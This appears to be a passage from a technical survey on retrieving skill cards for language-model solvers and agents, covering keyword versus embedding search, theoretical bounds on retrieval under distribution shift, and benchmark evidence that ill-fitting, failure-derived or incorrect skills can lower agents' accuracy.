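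The size of the top score is a poor guide to whether a card suits the problem, too. In the made-up library of 93,000 entries, a match on "domino" had a weight of about 6.9. If "cover" occurs in 1,900 entries, its weight is about 3.9. Without BM25's adjustments for repetition and length, the card on counting domino tilings then scores 10.8 for the damaged chessboard problem, even though its method is wrong there. An algebra problem might share five common words with its ideal card, each found in 30 percent of all entries. Each word would have a weight of about 1.2, so the ideal card would score only 6. A system that rejected every score below 8 would therefore inject the domino card for the chessboard problem and reject the ideal card for the algebra problem.

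BM25's weights also favour the wrong words here. The two domino problems are distinguished by the phrases "in how many ways" in one and "can they" in the other, but BM25 gives these phrases little weight because they are common throughout mathematics. It gives "domino" a lot of weight because the word is rare, even though it doesn't indicate which method to use.

An embedding search would probably make the same choice, since both problems are about covering a board with dominoes. It might also connect "fill a box with bricks" with "cover a board with dominoes", and so rank the colouring card higher. But that card would still have to outrank every card about dominoes to come first.

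### Similar wording and similar solutions

Searching by problem text works if problems with similar wording also have similar solutions. This fails for the chessboard problem, which is worded like the strip-tiling problems even though their method does not suit it. Its solution uses the same idea as that of the brick-packing problem, but the wording of the two has little in common.

The link mostly holds on familiar problems. If 89 of 90 domino entries counted tilings and one used colouring, a retriever that always returned a counting entry would usually be right. Its success would be little evidence of how it would do on the next problem that needed colouring.

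The retriever cannot compare solutions instead, because the new problem does not have one yet. When the summarising model in TRS adds a keyword such as "parity" to a card, it has the source problem's solution as input. The new problem's text contains no such word. A system could have the solver sketch an approach and then search with the sketch. But a solver that sketches a colouring argument has little need for the card, and one that doesn't would probably sketch a recurrence and retrieve the tiling cards again.

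### Two costs of learning from neighbours

*Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect of a broken link in a simpler setting. The system stores m examples, each a question with a yes-or-no answer. For a new question, it retrieves the n most similar examples, and the learner gives their majority answer. The stored examples come from one distribution, P, and the new questions from another, Q, which makes this a domain adaptation problem.

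Let η_P(x) be the probability that the answer to question x is yes among the stored examples, and η_Q(x) the same probability among new questions. The reliability of the stored answers at x is

s(x) = max{ (η_P(x) − ½) / (η_Q(x) − ½), 0 }

If the answer is yes for 90 percent of the new questions of some kind and 70 percent of the stored ones, s is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The stored answers also lean toward yes, but less strongly. If only 30 percent of the stored answers are yes, they lean toward no, which is wrong for most of the new questions, and s is 0.

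Three numbers then describe how much P and Q may differ:

- κ is the lowest value of s that counts as reliable.
- ε is the largest share of new questions on which s may fall below κ.
- λ limits the difference in the mix of questions. No kind of question may be more than λ times as common among new questions as among stored ones, or less than 1/λ times as common.

Excess risk is a classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. For any classifier, Zhu and colleagues prove that

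excess risk on new questions ≤ ε + (λ/κ) × excess risk on stored questions

Even if a classifier gets every unreliable question wrong, this adds at most ε to its error. On the other questions, the best answer is the same under P and Q. Compared with P, these questions are at most λ times as common under Q, and a mistake on one of them adds at most 1/κ times as much error.

For the majority vote, with a large enough n and at least twice as many stored examples as retrieved ones, they obtain a more detailed bound:

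excess risk ≤ ε + (3Cλ²/κ^(β+1)) × max{ 2L(2n/m)^α, √(8(β+2)/n) }^(β+1)

Here L and α describe how gradually answers change between neighbouring stored questions, and C and β describe how rarely a new question is a close call between answers. Inside the maximum, the term with 2n/m accounts for the distance to the n retrieved neighbours, which are farther away when the store is small. The square-root term accounts for chance error when few examples vote. With α = 1, going from 16 to 64 retrieved examples halves the square-root term but quadruples the distance term. To keep the distance term from dominating, m must grow roughly as n^1.5, or about 512 stored examples for 64 retrieved ones, up to a constant. In a simulation with 64 retrieved examples, the error fell sharply as the store grew and levelled off near that size.

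More source problems can therefore reduce the loss due to distance, provided they are of the right kind. If some kind of question is ten times as common among new questions as among stored ones, λ is at least 10, so the factor λ² in part of the bound is at least 100. The true loss may be far smaller, since the bound is only an upper limit.

A larger store, however, does not reduce the ε term. Zhu and colleagues prove that no rule that learns only from the stored examples can guarantee an excess risk below ε/2. Two imaginary worlds with identical stored examples illustrate why. On a share ε of new questions, the right answer is always yes in one world and always no in the other. A learner that sees only the stored examples must behave the same way in both, so its error rates on those questions add up to 100 percent across the two worlds. In at least one world, it therefore gets at least half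 of them wrong.

Suppose the neighbours vote yes or no on whether a recurrence is the right method for the chessboard problem. If every stored domino problem is labelled yes, the vote is yes whether it uses 5 neighbours or 500.

The theory does not cover the most extreme gap, a domain missing from the store altogether, because a finite λ requires every kind of new question to have some chance of appearing in the store. The simpler bound extends easily to this case. If a share u of new questions has no stored counterpart, a classifier can lose at most u on them, so u is added to ε.

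Zhu and colleagues compared retrieved examples with random examples from the new distribution. In a simulation with 100,000 stored examples, they reversed the stored answers in a region containing a fraction ε of new questions. With 16 examples in the prompt, the error from retrieval grew almost linearly with ε, but retrieval still did better than random examples until ε reached about 0.4. With more examples in the prompt, random examples became better at a much smaller ε.

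Zhu and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, predict how a particular person would rate the sentiment of a sentence. The raters in the dataset disagreed on about 40 percent of labels, so the correct answer for a sentence could depend on the person. Retrieving examples from that person's past ratings worked much better than choosing them from the same ratings at random. As the researchers mixed in more ratings by other people, retrieval performance declined steadily and was eventually worse than with random examples from the person's own ratings. Using the larger Qwen3.5-27B did not remove the bias.

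### When more retrieved examples make things worse

Retrieval has a limit even when stored and new problems follow the same rule. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, studied a model that has to predict a number from d input features by means of an unknown linear formula. The prompt contains a ordinary examples from all over the input space and n retrieved ones that cluster around the query. The model is a single simplified attention layer (attention is the operation by which language models combine the parts of a prompt), and its weights stay fixed. When the retrieved examples lie close to the query, its expected squared error is at most a constant times

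σ² + (d·a·σ² + d²·n·τ²)/(a + n)² + B²·[d/a + d²·(n/(a + n))²]

where σ² is the noise in ordinary answers, τ² the noise in retrieved answers and B the size of the formula's coefficients. The middle part is the effect of noise, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The last part is a systematic error, and it climbs towards a plateau, because the model learned from examples spread over the whole space and misreads a tight cluster. Somewhere between the two effects lies a best n. It does not increase with a, and it is smaller when the retrieved answers are noisier.

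In a real search, later results are usually worse than earlier ones. Guo and colleagues model this by letting the squared distance between the query and the result at rank i grow as i^q, with the noise variance growing in proportion. For q = 1, the twentieth result has 20 times the squared distance and 20 times the noise variance of the first. The bound on the systematic error then grows as n^(2q), so for any positive q it increases without limit as n grows.

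They saw a similar pattern with two older question-answering models, ATLAS and RAVEN. When they retrieved solved questions from a training set, accuracy first rose and then fell as they added more. They estimate that irrelevant examples begin to appear at about 20 examples on one dataset and 10 on the other. With passages from Wikipedia, accuracy rose slowly but kept rising. They attribute this to Wikipedia's size, since a large collection still has relevant passages far down the list. By the same reasoning, a skill library should run out of suitable cards soonest for its rarest strategies, and for a problem it does not cover, even the first result is unsuitable.

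Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, attribute the runaway error to the attention layer giving every retrieved example the same weight. Under the same noise, ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, has an error that falls as d/n for every positive q. A learner that combines noisy neighbours sensibly can therefore still learn from them. However, when a model trains on retrieved data and half of that data comes from another task, at least a quarter of the squared distance between the two tasks remains as error. Lad and Hao's bound on the chance of picking the wrong task also rises with the number of candidate tasks, unless the tasks are further apart.

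### From labelled examples to written skills

These results apply to skills if the question is a problem's wording and the answer is the strategy it needs. When the library lacks a domain, a new problem from that domain is far from every stored one. The chessboard corresponds to problems with similar wording that need different strategies, and ε is the share of new problems whose wording points to the wrong strategy. This share is likely to be high for what Sun and colleagues call transformative problems, where the familiar approach to a subject stops working, and adding more source problems of the usual kind would not lower it.

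The arithmetic of the bounds does not apply to cards. Retrieved answers are votes, so their errors can cancel out, but a recurrence and a colouring argument can't be averaged. Other cards can't outvote a wrong card in second place, though the solver can ignore it. Cards also contain information that a bare answer lacks. For example, the Trigger field on the tiling card includes "a question about the number of ways", so a careful solver could notice that the chessboard problem is a different kind of question.

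The largest difference is that the learner in the theory knows only what it learns from the examples, while a solver also has prior knowledge. The lower limit of ε/2 applies to rules that learn from the store alone, so it does not apply to a solver that already knows colouring arguments. The larger model did not help with the sentiment ratings, perhaps because general knowledge does not reveal how a particular stranger rates a sentence. Biau and Boyer's *A note on 𝑘-NN gating in RAG* does include a model's own prediction, and derives the best way to balance it against retrieved evidence for each query.

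For the same reason, neither theory establishes whether retrieval fails gracefully. Zhu and colleagues compare retrieved examples with random ones, not with a prompt that has none. The earlier *C-RAG* (Kang, 2024) does compare retrieval with a model working alone. It shows that retrieval lowers a certified limit on risk, but only if the retriever and the model are both good enough. When the library does not cover a problem, the retriever may not be.

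### Keyword search against embeddings

Zhao and colleagues compared retrievers on 1,000 mathematics problems, with Doubao Seed 2.0 as the solver, and on 1,000 programming problems, with Gemini-3-Flash.

| Retriever | Maths accuracy | Maths tokens | Coding accuracy | Coding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 2,240 | 72.0% | 20,206 |
| BM25 | 95.5% | 2,240 | 71.5% | 16,633 |
| Embedding | 94.8% | 2,268 | not reported | not reported |
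| Hybrid | 95.2% | 2,311 | 72.0% | 16,491 |

In mathematics, all three retrievers scored below the no-skill baseline, by 4, 11 and 7 problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that BM25 does best because formula patterns and theorem names identify a method well, whereas embeddings find hints that sound plausible but have the wrong structure. That would fit the chessboard example, but they do not report how often each retriever's card was wrong. With 1,000 problems, chance moves a score near 95 percent by about 0.7 points, or 7 problems, so the order of the three could easily change in another run.

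For programming they give the opposite explanation, that problems with different stories can share an algorithm, which embeddings detect and keywords miss. Their evidence is that hybrid search beats BM25 by half a point. The hybrid scores 72.0 percent in this comparison but 71.7 in the main results, with the same solver and type of search, so more than half of that lead could be variation between runs.

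Accuracy measures retrieval only indirectly, because a solver that gets 95.9 percent right on its own can still solve many problems when given bad cards. Identifying the retriever's own errors requires knowing which skill each problem needs.

### A benchmark that knows the right skill

Su, Long and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*. They took 5,400 tasks from six benchmarks whose labels showed what each task requires, such as a theorem or a medical calculator. For each label, a language model drafted a skill and experts revised it, removing anything that would reveal an answer. They added the resulting 636 skills to 25,626 others from public websites, so the retriever has to find the right skill among 26,262.

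The table shows how often the top result was a skill the task needed. In the last column, the model Qwen3-32B reranks BM25's top 50 results.

| Tasks | Skill needed | BM25 | Embedding (BGE) | BM25, reordered by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | a theorem | 57.2% | 66.8% | 77.4% |
| LogicBench | a pattern of inference | 12.0% | 4.1% | 31.4% |
| ToolQA | a way of using tools | 7.0% | 32.2% | 43.7% |
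| CHAMP | concepts for contest mathematics | 20.6% | 13.5% | 35.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench | a medical calculator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 91.2% |
| BigCodeBench | software libraries | 61.7% | 54.0% | 73.2% |

Retrieval works best when a task's wording shows which skill it needs, as when a question includes the name of a theorem or a program includes the name of a library. It works worst on logic problems. Suppose we know that Ana takes an umbrella whenever it rains and that she has none today. Deciding whether it is raining takes a rule of inference, whose description need not mention rain or umbrellas. Contest mathematics is also hard to search, for much the same reason as the chessboard example. Reordering the candidates with a model that reads them improves the results in every row, presumably because the model can consider what each skill is for. But reordering cannot add a skill missing from BM25's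 top 50, and it still puts some skill first when all 50 are useless.

Su and colleagues then injected the top result and measured accuracy. Averaged over all tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 50.8 percent without a skill, 54.3 percent with BM25's top result, 61.8 percent with the top result after reordering and 67.2 percent with the right skill. Imperfect retrieval helped on average, but BM25's top result lowered the model's accuracy on logic questions from 75.9 to 70.5 percent. The two other Qwen models also lost accuracy on these questions, while the two Llama models and one Mistral model, which had been less accurate without a skill, improved.

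We can use the formula for the change in accuracy to estimate h, the harm from a wrong skill. For logic questions, c is 1, since every needed skill is in the pool, and r is 0.12. The right skill adds 10.7 points on average, so a change of −5.4 points implies that h is about 7.6 points. With reordering, r rises to 0.314 and accuracy to 78.3 percent, which implies that h is only about 1.4 points. Wrong skills chosen by a model did much less damage than those chosen by keyword, perhaps because they were closer to the right pattern.

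The results on contest mathematics are more reassuring. BM25's top result was a skill annotated as needed for the problem in only a fifth of the CHAMP problems, yet injecting it raised the accuracy of all six models. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.5 to 70.4 percent, almost the 70.9 percent it reached with the annotated skills. With 223 problems, each score can be off by about three points, but it is unlikely that all six models improved by chance. Skills other than the annotated ones are apparently useful too, so a library that lacks a problem's annotated skills may still help a model solve it.

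### Fifty candidates and none that fits

In another of their tests, the model sees the names and descriptions of BM25's top 50 skills and chooses whether to load the full text of any of them. For 880 tasks, the pool contained a needed skill but the top 50 did not. These cases look the same to the model as ones where the library has no needed skill.

| Model | Loads a skill when a needed one is listed | Loads a skill when none is listed |
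|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.8% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 3.6% |

The older open models often loaded a skill even when nothing suitable was on the list, and Llama-3.3-70B loaded one slightly more often in that case than when a suitable skill was listed. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the most recent of the eight models that Su and colleagues tested, usually loaded nothing when no listed skill was suitable. Part of their advantage may come from the mix of tasks. GPT-5.4 loaded a skill for only 0.4 percent of logic questions, where BM25 misses the needed skill especially often, so it may rarely load skills for these questions whatever the list contains.

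None of the models was good at judging whether it needed help. Su and colleagues took tasks for which a suitable skill was on the list and compared those a model could solve alone with those it could not. Across all eight models, the loading rate was 36.9 percent in both groups.

### What a larger library hides

Adding skills to close gaps in a library also adds similar-looking skills. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* measures this side effect with two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, on practical tasks such as data analysis. The experiment covers 38 pairs of task and model in which every skill written for the task raised the pass rate by at least four points. The agent first works with only those skills, then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills that still include them. It picks from a list of names and short descriptions, without a retriever.

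Each run falls into one of three groups, depending on whether the agent used only helpful skills, at least one unhelpful skill, or no skills. The overall pass rate is the average of the groups' pass rates, weighted by their shares of runs. Both the shares and the pass rates can change when the library grows. Skill shadowing is the loss from changed shares, with pass rates held at their values in the large library. Context overhead is the loss from changed pass rates, with shares held at their values in the small library. The two losses add up to the total drop, apart from rounding.

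| Skills in the library | Drop in pass rate | Skill shadowing | Context overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 8 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| 102 | 14 points | 8 points | 6 points |
| 202 | 21 points | 14 points | 7 points |

The overhead estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero, but shadowing is clearly above zero in the two larger libraries. One task asked the agent to count coins in a video of a Mario game. The helpful skills had names such as "ffmpeg" and "object_counter", but the agent repeatedly chose "video-frame-extraction", which came from other tasks and had a description that sounded closer to the request.

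Such mix-ups are less common than one would expect from the name "shadowing". With 202 skills, Haiku used no skill in 66 percent of runs, up from 19 percent, and used an unhelpful one in only about 5 percent. Its losses came mainly from not using the listed skills at all. Sonnet kept using skills and picked at least one unhelpful skill in 14 percent of runs, but the shadowing estimate for Sonnet alone is 4 points and could be zero. The evidence that shadowing is the main cause therefore comes largely from Haiku.

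The list always included a helpful skill, so the experiment does not show what happens when none is available. Haiku tended to use no skills, which would be harmless in that case, but Sonnet used them readily, which could hurt its performance.

### A suitable skill on the wrong page

For an agent that works through many steps, a skill can be suitable at one moment and useless at the next. SkillAny, the system for operating websites, therefore searches its library again at every step. The score of a skill is

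score = α × similarity to the task + (1 − α) × similarity to the current page

with α = 0.5. The system compares each skill's description with the task instruction and with a short summary of the page, keeps the 20 best skills and shows the agent five of them.

Under this formula, the retriever could miss the skill for setting a homepage address. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the skill has a similarity of 0.6 to the task but only 0.1 to the page of projects that the agent is on, for a score of 0.35. Skills for browsing projects might have similarities of 0.4 to the task and 0.6 to the page, for a score of 0.5. If the library holds 20 of those, the right skill does not reach the shortlist. It would rank higher on the profile page, but the agent has to find that page without it.

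Ignoring the page does not solve the problem, however. On the shopping site, the agent succeeded on 30.3 percent of tasks when the search used only the task, 28.4 percent when it used only the page and 34.6 percent when it used both. The order was the same on the two other sites that Li and colleagues tested. When the system chose skills only at the start of the task, success on the shopping site was 27.4 percent, slightly below the 28.9 percent of an agent with no skills. With 187 tasks and one run each, that last difference may well be due to chance.

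SkillAny cuts its skills from overlapping stretches of past tasks, so several may describe almost the same procedure. When it chooses the five skills to return, it lowers a skill's score if the skill resembles one already chosen. This raised success on the shopping site from 31.1 to 34.6 percent. When no stored skill suits the problem, the same step would only make the unsuitable skills more varied.

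The library held few skills for changing anything on GitLab, and the agent used a retrieved skill in 31 percent of its steps there, compared with 56 percent on the shopping site. With GPT-4.1, it still completed 34.4 percent of the GitLab tasks, against 27.8 percent without skills. A rival system that retrieves whole past experiences completed 37.2 percent. Li and colleagues suspect that short skills suit GitLab less well because copying a repository or merging changes depends on conditions that earlier steps must set up. The completion rates cover all GitLab tasks, so they do not show whether the agent did worse than the no-skill baseline on the tasks for which it had no suitable skill.

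## How an ill-fitting skill leads a model astray

An unsuitable skill does no damage if the solver ignores it, and TRS simply instructs the solver to do so. But the solver may follow the skill mechanically, overlook a condition the skill depends on, or treat facts from the old problem as facts about the new one. It may also take unnecessary steps or give up an approach of its own that would have worked.

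With the tiling card in its prompt, a solver facing the damaged chessboard might set up a recurrence because that is the card's method, even though the card is meant for counting the number of ways to tile. It might also assume the board is a full rectangle, as in the source problem. Without the card, it might have started by counting the squares of each colour.

### Details from the wrong task

*SkillAligner* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose user wanted a high-power "sound column" subwoofer with Bluetooth and 3D surround sound for under $660. Without skills, the agent searched for the whole phrase and bought a matching product in three actions. With a skill that recommended searching for only a few distinguishing attributes, which is often sensible, it dropped "sound column", the words that named the product, and bought an ordinary TV soundbar.

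In other cases, an agent copies details from the old task. *G-Skill* (2026) reports two such errors by the small model Qwen3-4B. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the user asked for a blue item, but the retrieved skill came from the purchase of a wine-red one, and the agent chose wine red although blue was on the same page. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, the agent had already checked two countertops and found no apple. It went back to one of them because it mistook an apple in the retrieved example for one it had seen itself. Zhao and colleagues' rule against copying constants and answers onto a card should prevent some of these errors. It would not have helped with the subwoofer purchase, because the advice there contained no details from an old task.

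In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) measured how often skills do harm by running three agents on the same tasks with and without skill libraries for office work. The tasks were questions about US Treasury documents and edits to spreadsheets. Across 18 comparisons, they counted 553 rescues, where an agent succeeded only with skills, and 324 harms, where it succeeded only without them. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so some of both are probably due to chance.

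Tank and Nama read the records of all 81 harms on the Treasury questions. They concluded that in 59 of them the skill's procedure had displaced the agent's own reading of its input. For instance, the agent took a figure from the wrong table or year on a question it had read correctly without the skill. This happened even though the problems were familiar, since the skills came from failures on the same set of tasks.

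Skills can also waste effort when the agent succeeds. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 307 cases in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with a particular skill than with no skill or a different one. In 182 of these, the agent completed the task but used more tokens and more time, and at least one of the two more than doubled. The most common reason, in 114 cases, was that the agent followed steps meant for a larger job and did more than the task needed, most often extra checking.

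The other 125 cases were failures. In 86 of them, the agent got some requirement of the task wrong or left it out, and Dong and colleagues conclude that obviously irrelevant skills rarely cause failures. This is partly because they added public skills only if their descriptions closely resembled those of the benchmark's own skills, and the agent could decline to load them. Obviously irrelevant skills therefore had little opportunity to do harm. Only 38 of the 125 failures come from a comparison with a run without skills. In the other 87, the agent succeeded with a different skill, so the failing skill was worse than the alternative but may not have been worse than using no skill.

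### What skills fixed and what they broke

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2026) examines why agents succeeded or failed in 8,135 records of command-line tasks. Each task appeared in three conditions. In raw runs, the agent had no earlier experience to draw on. In workflow runs, it received cleaned-up records of earlier attempts, and in skill runs, it received a skill distilled from the same attempts.

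To develop the categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described in its own words why each of 240 sampled runs had ended as it did. This gave 238 usable labels, which the model merged into 12 types of outcome. A human annotator checked every label against three runs and found all the labels justified. The annotator also sorted the labels into the 12 types independently and agreed with the model on 95.8 percent. A model then applied the 12 types to 528 matched sets of three runs, one from each condition. The annotator did not check these later judgements.

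The model also classified how each skill had affected the run. It labeled 65.7 percent of cases as procedural anchoring, meaning the skill gave the agent a workable order of steps, a checklist or a plan for testing. It labeled only 4.5 percent as knowledge injection, meaning the skill supplied a fact the agent lacked. If skills work mainly by directing what a solver does next, a poorly matched skill can misdirect even a solver that has all the knowledge it needs.

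The 12 types fall into three groups:

| Outcome | Raw runs | Skill runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 312 | 326 |
| Failure in doing or checking the work | 197 | 124 |
| Failure in using guidance, or a limit such as time | 19 | 78 |

With skills, there were 73 fewer execution failures but 59 more failures in the last group, so there were only 14 more successes. By the benchmarks' own tests, the success rate rose from 59.1 to 61.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of −2.3 to +8.0 points for the difference. The overall gain may therefore be due to chance, although the types of failure changed a great deal.

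In most of the added failures, the agent misapplied or ignored guidance, which happened in 10.0 percent of skill runs and 0.8 percent of raw runs. This difference is partly due to the definition, because a raw run has no skill to misapply. The category also combines opposite mistakes, following a skill too closely and not following it at all. The model also mislabeled some runs, classifying 10.4 percent of raw runs as successes guided by a skill.

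Skills helped most with routine obstacles. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3 to 0.2 percent of runs, while errors in the algorithm fell only from 8.3 to 7.4 percent. That is discouraging for problems like the chessboard, where the hard part is finding the right method.

### Skills made from failed attempts

Jiang and colleagues wrote each skill from five earlier attempts at a task and tested it on that same task, so every task had a skill on its own subject. They varied how many of the five attempts had succeeded. The table shows success rates for skills written from the fewest and the most successful attempts.

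| Agent and benchmark | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

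Skills from successful attempts raised scores by an average of 21 points, and skills from failed attempts lowered them by an average of 7. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but all six results were drops. This matters for rare strategies, because a library may hold only skills from failed attempts at them. Such a skill can be about the right kind of problem and still make the solver less likely to solve it.

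The losses grew when the model that wrote the skills had no record of which attempts had failed. For skills written from three successful and two failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini scored 74.6 percent when the writing model had the outcomes. Without them, Gemini scored 40.0 percent, ten points below its score without skills. The writing model had presumably turned some of the mistakes into advice.

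### Why low precision did not lower success

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave agents a folder of 5 to 100 skills, one of which the task needed, and recorded which ones the agents opened. Actual-use precision is the share of opened skills that the benchmark lists as needed, averaged over runs. It fell from 29.6 percent with 5 skills to 3.3 percent with 100, but the success rate rose slightly, from 36.4 to 39.3 percent.

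Opening an unneeded skill does not necessarily cause failure. A related skill may help with part of a task, as it apparently did in Su and colleagues' contest mathematics problems, and an agent can read a skill without acting on it.

The fall in precision is also less alarming than it looks, because it probably reflects the larger folder rather than more frequent reliance on the wrong skill. Suppose an agent opens the whole folder in two thirds of its runs and nothing in the rest. Its average precision is then (2/3)/5, or 13 percent, with 5 skills and (2/3)/100, or 0.7 percent, with 100. Gemini's figures were 16.9 and 0.7 percent, and it opened the needed skill in roughly two thirds of runs at every folder size, so it was probably skimming everything.

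The needed skill was always in the folder, and even with 100 skills there, the agents opened it in 54 to 74 percent of runs, depending on the agent and the other skills. The steady success rate shows that agents can cope with unneeded skills alongside a suitable one. It is weaker evidence of how they handle a coverage gap, where every skill they open is unsuitable.

### A measurable pull towards the wrong tool

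In *When Not to Imitate*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an ill-fitting skill before the model acted on it. Their solvers choose among software functions, or tools. In the critical cases, the retriever returns a skill from a similar task that used a different tool, so the skill does not apply.

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. If one token scores d points higher than another, the model is e^d times as likely to write it. Lin and colleagues look at the point where the model is about to write the name of a tool, and define

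wrong-tool margin = highest score of a similar but wrong tool − highest score of the correct tool or of calling no tool

They use the score of the first token of each name. A positive margin means that the model leans towards a wrong tool.

Without skills, the margin was already 7.31, which makes the wrong tool about 1,500 times as likely as the best alternative. Adding two skills distilled only from successful runs raised it to 10.71, or about 45,000 times. Lin and colleagues call this the Skill Imitation Trap. They then tried skills that also state when the procedure applies, its warning signs, what to avoid and how to recover from an error. With two of these, the margin fell to 2.26, which still makes the wrong tool about ten times as likely.

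Part of this improvement may come from having more text in the prompt. The margin fell from 10.71 to 6.60 when Lin and colleagues padded the success-only skills to the same length with irrelevant text, and to 5.14 when they used additional procedural text instead. Only about half of the original margin, then, clearly depends on the warnings.

To check whether the model used the warnings, the researchers examined its attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The average weight on the warnings was 0.15 times the average weight on the procedure when the skill applied, 1.23 times when it did not, and 1.81 times after a failed step. The model thus drew on the warnings mainly when they mattered. Padding of the same length did not produce this pattern.

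Attention weights alone do not prove that the warnings changed the choice, so Lin and colleagues also blocked attention from the decision point to the warnings without changing the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the wrong-tool margin by 3.45 points, while blocking a random stretch of the same length had no such effect. They report that the block restored 69.4 percent of the difference between the two kinds of skill, but the margins above give only 41 percent (3.45/8.45). In the larger Qwen3-14B, the margin rose by only 0.27 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger model can get the same information by other routes, but the warnings may also have less effect on its choice.

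TRS cards have similar fields, such as Trigger, Avoid and Risk. These fields are limited by the experience they are based on. Lin and colleagues draw their warnings from failed runs similar to the successful one. With that method, the tiling card would include a warning about boards with missing squares only if a solver had already tried the recurrence on such a board and failed.

### Useful and toxic skills

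A skill can also be wrong in itself. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. The two skills in each pair were meant for the same situations, but the useful one contained a correct rule and the toxic one an incorrect rule. The solver, Qwen3-Coder-Next, completed 23 percent of 30 tasks without skills, 40 percent with useful skills and 20 percent with toxic ones.

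Those percentages correspond to about seven of the 30 tasks solved without skills, twelve with useful skills and six with toxic ones. A drop of one task is no evidence of harm. Even if the useful skills fixed five failures and caused none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Toxic skills also had little room to lower the score, since the solver could solve only seven tasks on its own. And the experiment does not measure the harm from a poor match, because a toxic skill has a false rule for the right situation, whereas the tiling card has a correct rule for a different one.

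Wang and colleagues are more concerned that a faulty skill can still have effects after it is deleted. An agent that follows the skill leaves a record of its mistaken actions, and a model that later distils new skills from that record may repeat the mistake in them. In most of the settings they examined, skills descended from suspect skills were more often suspect, but this is only a correlation. Four comparisons support their remedy more directly. In these, an agent either kept its written guidance for later tasks or discarded it after each one, and discarding it raised success by 3 to 28 points.

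### Leaving a method that would have worked

The worst errors occur when a solver that could have succeeded alone abandons its approach because of what it has read. GPT-5.4 made this error with its note about frames in *Useful Memories*. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem with scientific papers instead of skills. Its benchmark, DeR2, asks 14 models research questions in theoretical subjects and gives each model four amounts of help.

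| Material supplied | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 55.9% |
| The question and papers that contain the needed ideas | 62.9% |
| The same papers plus others on related topics that do not help | 51.2% |
| The question and the needed ideas, stated directly | 75.4% |

All 14 models did better with the relevant papers than with the question alone. When unhelpful papers were added to the relevant ones, 12 of the 14 did worse than with the question alone. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 64.2 to 53.7 percent, so it must have missed at least a tenth of the questions that it could answer unaided.

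Ying and colleagues call this a failure of reasoning mode switching. On their account, the model stops reasoning from its own knowledge when it receives documents, but fails to build a new argument from them. In the chessboard problem, the model would drop the idea of counting colours but fail to get a recurrence to work.

The scores fit this account but don't establish it. For five of the models, Ying and colleagues had another model classify 50 wrong answers in each condition. An average of 39 of the 50 lacked a central idea with the question alone, and 40 did with the full set of papers. Errors in the course of the reasoning were also about equally common in the two conditions, at 39 and 40. If switching modes caused a distinct kind of error, it did not show up in these categories. The papers are also much longer than skill cards and don't contain instructions for the model, so skills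 may not cause a loss of the same size.

### Where stronger solvers resist, and where they don't

A stronger solver is more likely to have its own method to weigh against a bad skill, and may be better at noticing that the skill does not fit. In Su and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rarely loaded a skill when none on the list was suitable. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) likewise reports that irrelevant skills pushed Kimi and Qwen, but not Claude, below their no-skill baselines.

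Tank and Nama's counts allow a fairer comparison, because a model can only lose tasks it could already solve. With skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 6 percent of the Treasury questions it had solved alone, compared with 22 percent for MiniMax-M2.7 and 24 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. Part of this gap may exist because Sonnet is more consistent between attempts, rather than better at resisting ill-fitting skills. A model that solves a task only half the time will often fail it on a second attempt, whatever is in the prompt. Each model also ran in different agent software.

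Lin and colleagues' results on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, show a similar trend within one family of models:

| Solver | No skills | Success-only skills | Skills with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.9% | 37.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.5% | 46.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% |

Success-only skills lowered the scores of the two smaller models and raised those of the two larger ones. The warnings gave the larger models almost no further gain. With 800 tasks, each score can be off by about 1.7 points, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

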